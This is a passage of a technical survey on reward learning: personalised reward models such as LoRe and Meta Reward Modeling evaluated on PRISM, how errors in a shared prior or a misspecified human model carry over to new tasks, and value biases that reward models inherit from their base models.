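Chatbot developers usually train one reward model on comparisons from many people and use it for everyone, which is complete pooling. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each person as a task. It starts from a pretrained reward model that summarises a prompt and its answer in 4,096 numbers, then learns a linear map from those numbers to a few component rewards. For a new person, it fits only the weights on those components.

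LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and to add up to one, so their reward function must be a weighted average of the components rather than any linear combination of them. Someone who dislikes what one component rewards can't give it a negative weight, so the system needs another component to represent the opposite taste.

One of the datasets is PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. Bose and colleagues learned the components from 643 of these people. Separate linear rewards for them would have 2.6 million parameters, while five components and their weights have about 23,700. That is still far more than the number of training comparisons, which was about 2,500 in total, or fewer than four per person. Sharing components greatly reduces the data needed, but the method also depends heavily on what the pretrained model has already learned.

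LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices by 643 new PRISM users, and a pooled model predicted 61.0%. On Reddit TLDR, where annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, LoRe scored 66.2% on new annotators and the pooled model 60.0% when each known annotator supplied 100 comparisons. With 150 comparisons each, the gap was smaller, at 66.7% to 64.3%. LoRe also scored higher on PersonalLLM, by 93.3% to 86.4% for the most diverse users, but PersonalLLM simulates its users as weighted sums of ten existing reward models, so LoRe's central assumption is true by construction.

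Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* and allowed negative weights. Fitting a new person's weights is then a logistic regression, which is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local optimum as EM did with groups of drivers.

Simulated users each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model had to learn useful components from the users' comparisons alone. With ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's choices. When it had at least 32 components, more than the 13 properties behind the data, greater disagreement among users hardly reduced its performance.

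Another comparison shows why the system needs to know who gave each answer. When Barreto and colleagues took the features of a pooled reward model and fitted new weights on them for each user, the result was no better than the pooled model. Training a model to predict everyone's average choice does little to make it represent the properties that people disagree about.

### More people or more answers

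Bose and colleagues don't prove how well their method generalises to new people, but Barreto and colleagues prove a bound for reward models that take the person into account. Suppose $m$ people, drawn at random from the population, each answer $n$ comparisons. Let $\hat L$ be a fixed model's average loss on these comparisons and $L$ its expected loss over the whole population, on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

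$$|L-\hat L|\le\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac2\delta$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies between people. More answers per person reduce only the first term. For illustration, let $V_{\text{within}}=0.04$, $V_{\text{between}}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$.

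| People | Comparisons from each | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

One answer each from a thousand people is more useful than unlimited answers from a hundred. Learning the components, though, takes more than one answer per person, because a single answer can't show which tastes go together.

A second bound, for choosing the best model from a set, grows with the logarithm of the set's size. Neither result is specific to weighted sums. The second bound compares the learned model with the best one in the set, so it gives no guarantee for a person whom even the best model describes badly. An example is the owner who cares about the rug but not the parquet, if no model in the set separates the two.

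### Meta Reward Modeling

LoRe learns each person's weights from nothing, which is risky with four comparisons. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, add a learned starting point for the weights, using the approach of MAML. In their method, Meta Reward Modeling, the inner update takes one gradient step on 10% of a person's comparisons and changes only the weights. The outer update changes both the starting weights and the components. It reduces the following sum over a small batch of people, where $L_i$ is person $i$'s loss on their other comparisons after the inner update:

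$$\sum_i\sigma\left(\frac{L_i-\tau}{\gamma}\right)L_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\tau$ is a threshold set so that about half of the people in the batch lie above it, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. This weighting favours people whose choices are hard to predict. If two people have losses of 0.4 and 1.2 and the threshold is 0.8, their losses get weights of 0.31 and 0.69. A high loss can mean unusual tastes, but it can also mean careless answers, and the formula treats both the same way.

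Cai and colleagues use only two components. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, so the model effectively describes a person's taste with a single number. The adaptation is also slight. On PRISM the learning rate is 0.001, so the first step of Adam, their optimiser, moves each weight by about 0.001. Unless the starting weights are tiny or the components nearly cancel, such a step can only reverse the ranking of answers whose scores were already close.

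They evaluated the method on 1,287 PRISM users and 40 Reddit TLDR annotators. Half the people in each dataset served as new users, and the table gives the average accuracy over everyone. "Older" and "newer" refer to two versions of the pretrained reward model that supplies the 4,096 numbers.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 comparisons | Reddit TLDR, 150 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
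| VPL | 64.3% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older version | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer version | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

The main result on PRISM is 65.3%, against 64.4% for the pooled model, but the pooled model appears to use the older version. When both use the same version, the gain is half a point. The best of the six other personalised methods tested on PRISM tied with the pooled model. On Reddit TLDR, where each annotator supplied far more comparisons, the gain with the same version is about one point.

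LoRe's 63.0% is eight points below the figure Bose and colleagues reported for the same dataset. Both teams averaged over 20 random splits, so chance can't explain the gap, and neither paper resolves it. The lower figure is easier to believe, because a gain of ten points from fewer than four comparisons per new person would be remarkable.

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Without the learned starting point, accuracy on new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled model's accuracy. Without the emphasis on hard-to-predict people, it fell only to 64.5%. A second component helped slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Either these people's tastes differ in few ways that matter for the test, or a handful of comparisons is too few to reveal the others.

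### The worst-off tenth

For the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, Meta Reward Modeling predicted only 37.9% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of this shortfall could be luck, because Cai and colleagues identified the worst tenth by the same test results that they then averaged, and on a small test set some people will score badly by chance. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the shared components describe these people's tastes backwards.

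*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, reports that PRISM contains about 19.5 comparisons per person, so half of a person's data would be about ten. Suppose the method predicted each choice correctly with probability 0.65 for everybody. The binomial distribution then gives the accuracy that the worst-off groups would have through luck alone.

| Test comparisons per person | Worst tenth | Worst fifth | Worst half |
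|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.2% | 32.3% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 37.4% | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| 20 | 46.0% | 49.9% | 56.6% |
| Reported for new users | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |

If each person had ten test comparisons, luck alone would reproduce all three reported figures to within about half a point. That match is probably a little too close, since people must differ somewhat and real differences would lower the figures. Cai and colleagues give the size of their data in conversations, about six per person, so the number of test comparisons is uncertain. If it was 20, luck would not explain about eight points of the worst tenth's shortfall. It is very unlikely to have been as low as four, because luck alone would then produce lower figures than those reported.

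So we can't tell from the 37.9% whether the prior fits a tenth of the population badly. A fairer test would use half of each person's test answers to pick out the worst tenth, then score that group on the other half. If the low score was due to luck, the group's accuracy would return to about 65%.

Luck would also explain why emphasizing hard-to-predict people in training raised accuracy for the worst tenth only from 37.2% to 37.9%, since no training objective can help people whose low scores came from an unlucky test. On Reddit TLDR, each annotator has nearly 1,900 test comparisons, so luck changes a person's score by only about a point. Cai and colleagues mention below-chance accuracies only for PRISM.

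How much a better prior could help depends partly on how consistent people are. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to judge four chatbots without knowing which was which. Each participant rated and ranked the four in the same session, and the ratings and rankings agreed on just under 80% of pairs. If PRISM comparisons are about as noisy, even a perfect model of each person would fall well short of 100% accuracy.

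Some shortfalls come from reward models failing to infer users' criteria, rather than from noise. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model given each user's actual criteria reached 98% to 99%, so the answers were consistent, but the best reward model reached only 75.9%.

### Later results from 2026

Kirk and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a chatbot for each person makes people like it more than generic fine-tuning or a prompt that describes the person. One of their four chatbots learned from each participant's own earlier ratings and represented each person as a weighted sum of shared components. This sum is an input to the language model rather than a reward. Another chatbot learned from everyone's pooled ratings. After seeing one answer from each chatbot, participants chose the personalised one 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%. After whole conversations, they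 rated the personalised chatbot 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Pooled training had already raised ratings by 4.33 points over the original model, so most of the benefit came from what the participants had in common.

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) found a larger difference between PRISM users in how they use the rating scale. Raj predicts person $j$'s score as $\alpha_j r+\beta_j$, a weighted sum of a pooled reward $r$ and a constant component. Fitting the two weights separately for each person reduced the error in predicted scores by 7.0% compared with using a single scale for everyone. Partial pooling, with the same own-data weight as in the rug example, reduced it by 8.6%. Accuracy on pairs stayed exactly the same, because stretching or shifting a person's scale doesn't change which answer they prefer.

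In September, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested Meta Reward Modeling on simulated users in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. With the smaller of their two language models, it reached 69.6% on UltraFeedback data with two kinds of user, against 49.9% for the pooled model. On PersonalLLM it reached 58.2% against 48.8%, but with four kinds of UltraFeedback user the gain was only one point. Most of these gains are far larger than the half point on PRISM. The method can evidently personalise when users disagree strongly in a few ways, as simulated users do by design.

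Wang and colleagues' own method did better still, by 2 to 6 points across the three datasets and two language models. It uses each of a person's comparisons to directly change a large weight matrix inside the reward model, with no small set of components. New answers then score higher if they resemble the ones that person chose and lower if they resemble the ones that person rejected. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few shared rewards may be too restrictive for complex preferences, but their comparison is only indirect evidence for this because the two methods also adapt differently. Their re-runs of other methods also call for caution because VPL scored about 50% on the data with two kinds of user, while Poddar and colleagues had reported about 75% with other language models.

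## How an error passes from one task to another

With partial pooling, the estimate for a new home depends partly on what the system learned in other homes. If it learned something false there, the estimate will be wrong even when the new owner demonstrates everything correctly. The argument has four premises:

1. The system estimates the shared prior from the evidence in its source tasks.
2. In many source tasks, that evidence or the system's interpretation of it is wrong in the same direction.
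3. In a new task, the shared prior keeps a share of the estimate, $1-w$.
4. The new task's own data are too few or too uninformative to bring $w$ close to 1.

The new estimate is therefore wrong in the same direction as the estimates for the source tasks. The first premise is true of any learned prior, and the third follows from Bayes' rule, so the open questions are how often source tasks share an error and how quickly a new task's data outweigh the prior.

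If the source tasks are wrong by $b$ on average and the new home's readings average the true weight $\theta$, the estimate is $w\theta+(1-w)(\theta+b)$, so

$$\hat\theta-\theta=(1-w)\,b$$

Suppose the true rug weight is −5 in every home, and the system assumes $\tau^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$ as before. The robots in the source homes had a sensor that missed glass tables, so they treated some blocked detours as open. Owners who had to cross the rug because a table was in the way therefore seemed hardly to mind crossing it. Suppose this made the weight appear to be −2 in every source home. The robot in the new home has a working sensor.

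| Demonstrations in the new home | Own-data weight | Estimate if all 20 source homes are wrong by 3 | Estimate if one of the 20 is wrong by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −2.6 | −4.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −3.5 | −4.93 |
| 16 | 0.80 | −4.4 | −4.97 |
| 64 | 0.94 | −4.8 | −4.99 |

With one bad source home, the centre moves by only 3/20 = 0.15, and the error after one demonstration is 0.12. With twenty bad source homes, that error is 2.4. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes like the missing tables, where the system is wrong about which options a person had. In extreme cases, such mistakes can push the inferred reward towards the opposite of the true one.

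Whether an error matters depends on the choice being made. In a room where the break-even penalty is 4, the robot with the bad prior drives over the rug after one or four demonstrations. After 16, it goes round, even though its estimate is still off by 0.6. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) has a similar threshold for bandits, which are problems of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The best option paid 0.6 on average and the runner-up 0.5, and the learner allowed for a difference of 0.05 between the source task and the new one. Source data that put the best option at 0.49 still gave a smaller provable benefit. At 0.40, the benefit was gone, because the best option ranked below the runner-up even with the allowance.

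### Common errors and isolated ones

Most real cases lie between one bad home and twenty. Let each source home's error have standard deviation 3, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two homes. The error in the centre of a prior learned from $M$ homes then has standard deviation

$$3\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

| Correlation between errors | 20 source homes | 1,000 source homes |
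|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Adding homes reduces the effect of independent errors but not of errors the homes share. Even if the correlation between homes' errors is only 0.1, the last 980 of a thousand homes do very little to reduce the overall error. A manufacturer with a thousand homes would do better to find out what their errors have in common than to recruit a thousand more.

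The arithmetic is the same if the estimates from the source homes were correct for those homes but the new home is different. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) warns that a single prior for all tasks can cause negative transfer in that case. Bad source data also did not cause the negative transfer that Xu and colleagues measured in simulated houses. An error shared by the source homes is harder to notice than a real difference, because the estimates from those homes all agree and the new home looks typical.

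### A spread that is too small

So far only the centre of the prior was wrong. Adding the same amount to every home's weight doesn't change how much the homes appear to differ, so the faulty sensor could leave $\tau^2$ unchanged, but other shared errors would change it.

Suppose the rug's true weight varies across homes around −5 with variance 1, but trained installers gave the demonstrations in the source homes. Each installer gave the rug only 40% of the weight the owner gives it. The learned centre is again −2, but the differences between homes also shrink to 40% of their true size, which reduces the variance to 0.16. The new owner is typical, with a weight of −5, and demonstrates in person.

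| Demonstrations in the new home | Estimate with the wrong centre only | Estimate with the wrong centre and spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.6 | −2.1 |
| 4 | −3.5 | −2.4 |
| 16 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| 64 | −4.8 | −4.2 |

*Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) states that, with a noise variance of 1, the prior outweighs the data until the number of observations exceeds one divided by the prior's variance. For the rug, this threshold is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so it rises from 4 demonstrations to 25. The installers' shared habit made the prior's centre wrong, and their agreement makes the system more confident in that centre.

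*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) widens a learned prior to allow for errors in a covariance estimated from a limited number of tasks. Those errors shrink as the number of tasks grows, but the installers' error would be just as large after a million homes, and their data wouldn't show how much to widen the prior to allow for it.

### A missing feature

Enough informative data from the new home will overcome a wrong centre or a narrow spread in the prior. It won't correct the error from a missing feature, because the model has no weight for that feature to adjust.

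The feature still influences how people behave, though. The system attributes that influence to the features it does have, and these attributions then enter the shared prior. Suppose owners in the source homes dislike noise. Their true rewards are −1 for each step, −5 for each rug square and −3 for each square of bare floor, where the wheels rattle. The robot has features only for steps and rug squares. Since every square that is not rug is bare floor,

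$$-\text{steps}-5\,\text{rug}-3\,(\text{steps}-\text{rug})=-4\,\text{steps}-2\,\text{rug}$$

The system learns a step weight of −4 and a rug weight of −2, which fit the source homes perfectly, so no test in those homes could reveal a problem. The robot then moves to a home with silent cork floors, where the true weights are −1 and −5. In a room like the first one, with two rug squares and a detour of two extra steps, the robot crosses the rug because, under the learned prior, the detour loses 8 points and the rug only 4. Under the true weights, the detour loses 2 points and the rug 10, so the robot should have taken the detour.

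The robot's two features are enough for this home, so accurate demonstrations would eventually correct the weights. If some rooms had cork floors and others bare wood, no single pair of weights would fit every room.

### A wrong model of how people choose

All the tasks also share a likelihood, the rule that connects a person's reward to their behaviour. If that rule is wrong, the system makes the same error in the new home as in the source homes. Suppose it turns every true weight of −5 into a reading of −2. The prior is centred on −2 and the new home's readings average −2, so the estimate stays at −2 whether the system sees one demonstration or a thousand. The formula $(1-w)b$ no longer applies, because the readings also contain the error $b$.

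Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn from data how people plan. In their example, a student plans to finish a paper in two weeks and misses the deadline. A system that assumes good planning might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep. They assumed that a person plans the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks, so the tasks share a planning method but each has its own reward. They call this assumption very strong, since people may well have different habits in different tasks.

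Even with that assumption, behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. In every task, a person who perfectly maximises a reward $r$ acts exactly like a person who perfectly minimises $-r$. Shah and colleagues tried two methods for resolving this ambiguity. One trains a neural network to imitate the person's planning in tasks whose rewards are known, then holds the network fixed and finds the rewards that make it reproduce the person's behaviour in other tasks. The other, which needs no known rewards, first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the network and all the rewards together.

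They tested both on 8,000 random mazes with twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator, such as short-sighted or overconfident ones, with and without random errors. The table shows the reward obtained by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model of the demonstrator | Reward obtained |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed softmax | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
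| Learned without known rewards, starting from optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from random | 2.6% |

When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, the version in the last row predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves 72.4% of the time, and no other version exceeded 63.6%. Yet its inferred rewards were almost worthless. A manufacturer that checked only how well its robots predict their owners' behaviour could miss this kind of shared error.

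Learning the planning method also reduced performance. With optimal demonstrators, the two learned networks reached about 87%, while an exact planner reached 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the bias. But the exact planner obtained only 8.7% from a softmax demonstrator, compared with at least 87.5% from each biased demonstrator that made no random errors. Unmodelled randomness did more damage here than systematic bias, perhaps because a robot in these mazes does well once it has found the best square, and even a biased demonstrator usually reaches that square. *Human irrationality* (2021) found more harm from bias. Treating a short-sighted person as a softmax chooser did far more damage than the short-sightedness itself.

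### How large the damage from a wrong choice model can be

In theory, it can be very large. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that if a system assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. The reason lies in potential shaping. A robot that assumes a discount factor $\gamma_2$ cannot distinguish two rewards that differ by $\gamma_2\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, so it may settle on either. If the person's discount factor is really $\gamma_1$, this difference is

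$$\gamma_2\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\left[\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\right]+(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is harmless, but the rest is a real reward for entering $s'$. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96 and $\Phi=1{,}000$ in one state, the reward for entering that state is 10 points. $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, so the error can be too. Skalse and Abate proved that the error can also be arbitrarily large when the model of the environment is slightly wrong.

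Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too constructed tiny deviations in behaviour that cause huge errors, but consider them contrived. Under two assumptions, they bound the expected squared error of the reward parameters by

$$\frac{2}{\kappa}\;\mathbb E_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

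Here $\pi^*$ is the person's true behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ is the behaviour that the model predicts for the true reward, and the average is over the states the person visits. The two assumptions are that the data identify a single reward and that the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere by at least $\kappa$.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash. As the researchers changed their model of the player from near-optimal play towards an imitation of these people, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell, with no sign that a small modelling error could ruin the inference. However, the reward in this game had only one unknown number.

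The two results conflict less than they seem to. One assumes a single identifiable reward, which rules out the invisible differences in Skalse and Abate's proof. Even without those differences, $\kappa$ can be very small. For an owner with a penalty of 5 in the first room, the curvature is about 1/750, so the multiplier $2/\kappa$ is at least 1,500. Inference is stable where the evidence narrows down the reward well, but a shared prior has little influence there. Where the evidence is weak, a good prior could limit the damage by making very large values of $\Phi$ improbable. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards for this reason, but note that the true reward has to remain among them.

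A wrong value of $\beta$, the softmax confidence parameter, is considered harmless because it only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, which changes no preference. Sharing between tasks can make it harmful. Suppose the source owners are careless, with $\beta=0.4$, while the new owner has $\beta=1$, and the system assumes 1 for everyone. True weights of −1 per step and −5 per rug square then appear as −0.4 and −2 in the source homes, but correctly in the new home. The system averages the two sets of values, giving the new home's a weight $w$ that is larger where its demonstrations reveal more. If they reveal more about steps ($w=0.8$) than about rugs ($w=0.2$), the estimates are −0.88 and −2.6. A rug square then seems about three times as bad as a step instead of five times.

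The multitask model of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf would avoid this problem because it gives each task its own $\beta$ and fixes the total of the rewards. But it still relies on the softmax rule for every task.

### Hazards that every designer leaves out

Source tasks can also have hand-written rewards, and designers may make the same mistakes. The best evidence comes from self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications and examines the reward functions of ten in detail. Nine of the ten allowed a comparison between a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip. Seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score.

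They then calculated the highest crash rate at which each reward would still favour driving over staying parked. For all nine, that rate was higher than the crash rate of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. Even for the strictest reward, it was about 2,000 times that driver's rate. All nine erred in the same direction, by allowing too many crashes, though one was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

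The designers also had a common reason to set the collision penalty too low. If the penalty is large, a system that still drives poorly can learn never to move, so a small penalty makes training easier. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned behaviour satisfied them. Anyone facing the same training problem might make the same adjustment. A system that learned from these rewards how heavily to penalise collisions would also penalise them too lightly, and adding 90 more rewards designed in the same way would not correct the error.

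Omissions work the same way. A reward that counts progress but leaves out passenger comfort does not penalize harsh braking. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers working on self-driving cars still give too little attention to reward design.

Methods that combine several designers' rewards can make a shared omission look like strong evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* assumes that the written rewards are independent given the true reward, so it multiplies their likelihoods. Suppose five designers each write a reward for the first room and forget the rug, so the robot crosses it. For simplicity, each designer can choose only between a reward that makes the robot cross and one that makes it go round. With $\beta=1$, the omission has a likelihood of 0.88 if the true penalty is 0 and 0.12 if it is 2, a ratio of 7.4.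 Five independent omissions would favour a penalty of zero by $7.4^5$, or about 22,000 to 1. If all five designers worked from the same template, their omissions would amount to only one piece of evidence, and the correct ratio would still be 7.4.

In that paper's user studies, designing separate rewards took 51% less time than designing a single one and reduced the loss in new environments by 70%. In the grid-world study, though, the researchers showed participants the correct behaviour and asked them to write rewards that produce it, so a hazard that nobody had thought of could not arise.

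### Errors that the new task's data cannot reveal

In the calculation for the rug, $n$ should count only demonstrations that carry information about the weight being estimated. Suppose data from the source homes give a weight of −2, with variance 1, for driving close to an open fire, but the true weight is −5. The new owner then demonstrates a thousand errands in rooms without a fireplace. If the rug weight began with the same error of 3, its error is now about 0.01 on average. For the fire, $n$ is zero, so $w$ is zero and the estimate stays at −2 however many errands the owner demonstrates in those rooms.

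In the lava world of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designer's reward carried no information about lava either, but the robot remained uncertain and kept away. That caution requires a prior that is wide for untested features. A prior learned from a thousand homes replaces the uncertainty with a narrow distribution around −2. If the robot plans for the worst of a hundred samples from this prior, that sample is typically about −4.5, which still understates the danger.

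Correlations in the shared prior can partly correct the error. If careful owners tend to be careful about everything, the prior may give the rug weight and the fire weight a correlation of 0.8. Sixteen demonstrations with rugs then move the rug weight from −2 to −4.4, and the correlation moves the fire weight to −3.9. This helps only because the same error affected both weights. If the prior had been right about rugs and wrong about fires, the demonstrations would have given no reason to change either weight.

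The robot's behaviour may eventually supply the missing evidence, depending on the direction of the error. If the prior understates a danger, the robot drives too close to the fire and the owner objects, possibly after the damage is done. If the prior overstates the danger, the robot always takes the long way round, and the owner may never notice the mistake. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* shows a related effect in source data. A learner trying to maximise its payoff rarely sampled an option that looked poor in the source task, so there was little evidence of that option's value there.

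### Is the harm bounded?

However, a slightly wrong prior may do only slight harm. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this for bandits in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*. In their setting, an environment is a list of average rewards, one for each action, drawn from a true prior $P_\theta$. The learner uses a prior $P_{\theta'}$, which may be wrong, to take $H$ actions, and sees the reward of each.

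The theorem covers algorithms whose choices depend on the posterior in a stable way. An algorithm is *n-Monte Carlo* if replacing one prior with another changes its probabilities of choosing actions by at most $n$ times the change in the posterior. Thompson sampling, which draws one environment from the posterior and takes the best action for it, has $n=1$. Both changes are measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let $\varepsilon$ be this distance between $P_\theta$ and $P_{\theta'}$. If the best and worst actions' average rewards never differ by more than $B$ under the true prior, then

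$$\left|R(\theta,\mathrm{alg}(\theta))-R(\theta,\mathrm{alg}(\theta'))\right|\le 2nH^2\varepsilon B$$

where $R(\theta,\mathrm{alg}(\theta'))$ is the expected total reward when the environment comes from $P_\theta$ and the algorithm uses $P_{\theta'}$.

The proof shows that the two posteriors differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average at every step. The choices therefore differ by at most $2n\varepsilon$ at each step, and the whole course of events by at most $2nH\varepsilon$. If events take a different course, the learner loses at most $BH$. Multiplying the last two quantities gives the bound, $2nBH^2\varepsilon$. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which the loss is about $nH^2\varepsilon/2$ when average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so in the worst case the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

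The loss is thus at most proportional to the distance between the priors, but the factor $H^2$ makes the bound weak. No learner can lose more than $BH$ in total, so the bound adds no information once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/(2nH)$, though the actual loss may still be small. For ten decisions with Thompson sampling, that threshold is 0.05. Two normal priors with variance 1 and centres 3 apart have a distance of 0.87, which is too large for the bound to be useful even for a single decision. If one source home in twenty is bad, the centres are 0.15 apart and the distance is 0.06, so the bound is useful only up to eight decisions. (Normal priors have no fixed $B$, so the theorem has a separate version for them with an extra logarithmic term.)

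Simchowitz and colleagues show that about four times as many source tasks are enough to halve $\varepsilon$. In an experiment with six correlated options, a learner that estimated both the mean and the covariance of the prior performed almost as well as one that knew the true prior. A learner that estimated only the mean, and wrongly assumed that the options were uncorrelated, levelled off well below both.

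These results assume that the learner observes the reward of every action it takes, both in the bandit and in the more general setting the theorem extends to. A robot that infers what its owner wants sees only demonstrations or comparisons. The proof might still work with these as the observations, but one step requires that, for a given environment, the observations have the same distribution under both priors. In other words, the learner's likelihood has to be correct, which means knowing how noisy the rewards are if it sees them, or having the right model of how people choose if it doesn't.

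The estimate of the prior has a similar weakness. More source tasks bring it closer to the true prior only if the source rewards are right on average. If every source home understates the rug penalty by 3, the estimate converges to a prior at distance 0.87 from the true one, and adding homes only increases the system's confidence in it. A bandit learner that tried crossing the rug would see the loss of 5 points in its next reward, but the household robot would see wheel marks instead of a reward, and would learn from them only if it already knew that its owner minds them.

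## Pretrained language models as a prior that many reward models share

Developers almost always train a chatbot's reward model starting from a pretrained language model rather than from random parameters. The language model has already learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text, and has usually been trained further to follow instructions. Developers replace the part that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number, then use the Bradley–Terry formula to train the network on pairs of answers that people have compared.

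Pretraining is expensive, so most developers use one of a few published models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, were built on a version of Meta's Llama 3 in December 2024. The model from which a reward model's training starts is called its *base model*. As with MAML, limited training leaves the parameters near their starting point, so the base model acts as a prior shared by all the reward models trained from it. LoRe and similar personalised reward models also have this kind of prior, since they compute their components from a pretrained model's output.

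The comparison with a learned prior is loose, because pretraining doesn't fit anything to a set of reward-inference tasks. The manufacturer estimated its prior from the rewards of many homes. A language model is trained only to predict text, though that text contains plenty of evidence about what people value. Pretraining also provides no estimate of $\tau^2$, so the developer's training settings determine how much weight the starting point gets.

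*WorldPM* (2025) comes closer to a shared prior in the full sense. It describes a model trained on preference data from the StackExchange forums and then fine-tuned on three other datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons. Training on the forum data first improved results by more than 5% on many of the tests.

### Love and freedom

If the base model acts as a prior, reward models with different bases should differ even when they learn from the same comparisons. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reported an early sign of this using *exhaustive token search*, a method it introduced. The method scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as the answer to a question, then ranks the tokens. One developer had trained two reward models on the same data, one based on Llama and one on Google's Gemma. When asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, the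 Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to variants of "Love".

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this pattern was general. They took ten leading reward models from RewardBench, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, and wrote 54 prompts. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in varying words. Scoring a whole vocabulary for every prompt would have taken too much compute, so in this test they scored only words from two dictionaries psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary covers *agency*, the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, relationships with others ("love", "friends").

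When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect value and not just a bias toward certain words. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings followed normal distributions, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

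The labels "agency" and "communion" describe a relative difference. The ten highest-scoring tokens of the Llama-based models included, on average, 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Those of the Gemma-based models included, on average, 5 communion words and no agency words.

The second dictionary covers five moral themes, and its results are harder to interpret. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both questions, so those differences may have little to do with values.

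The ten public models also differ in ways other than their base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of model family from the effect of size.

### The same difference before reward training

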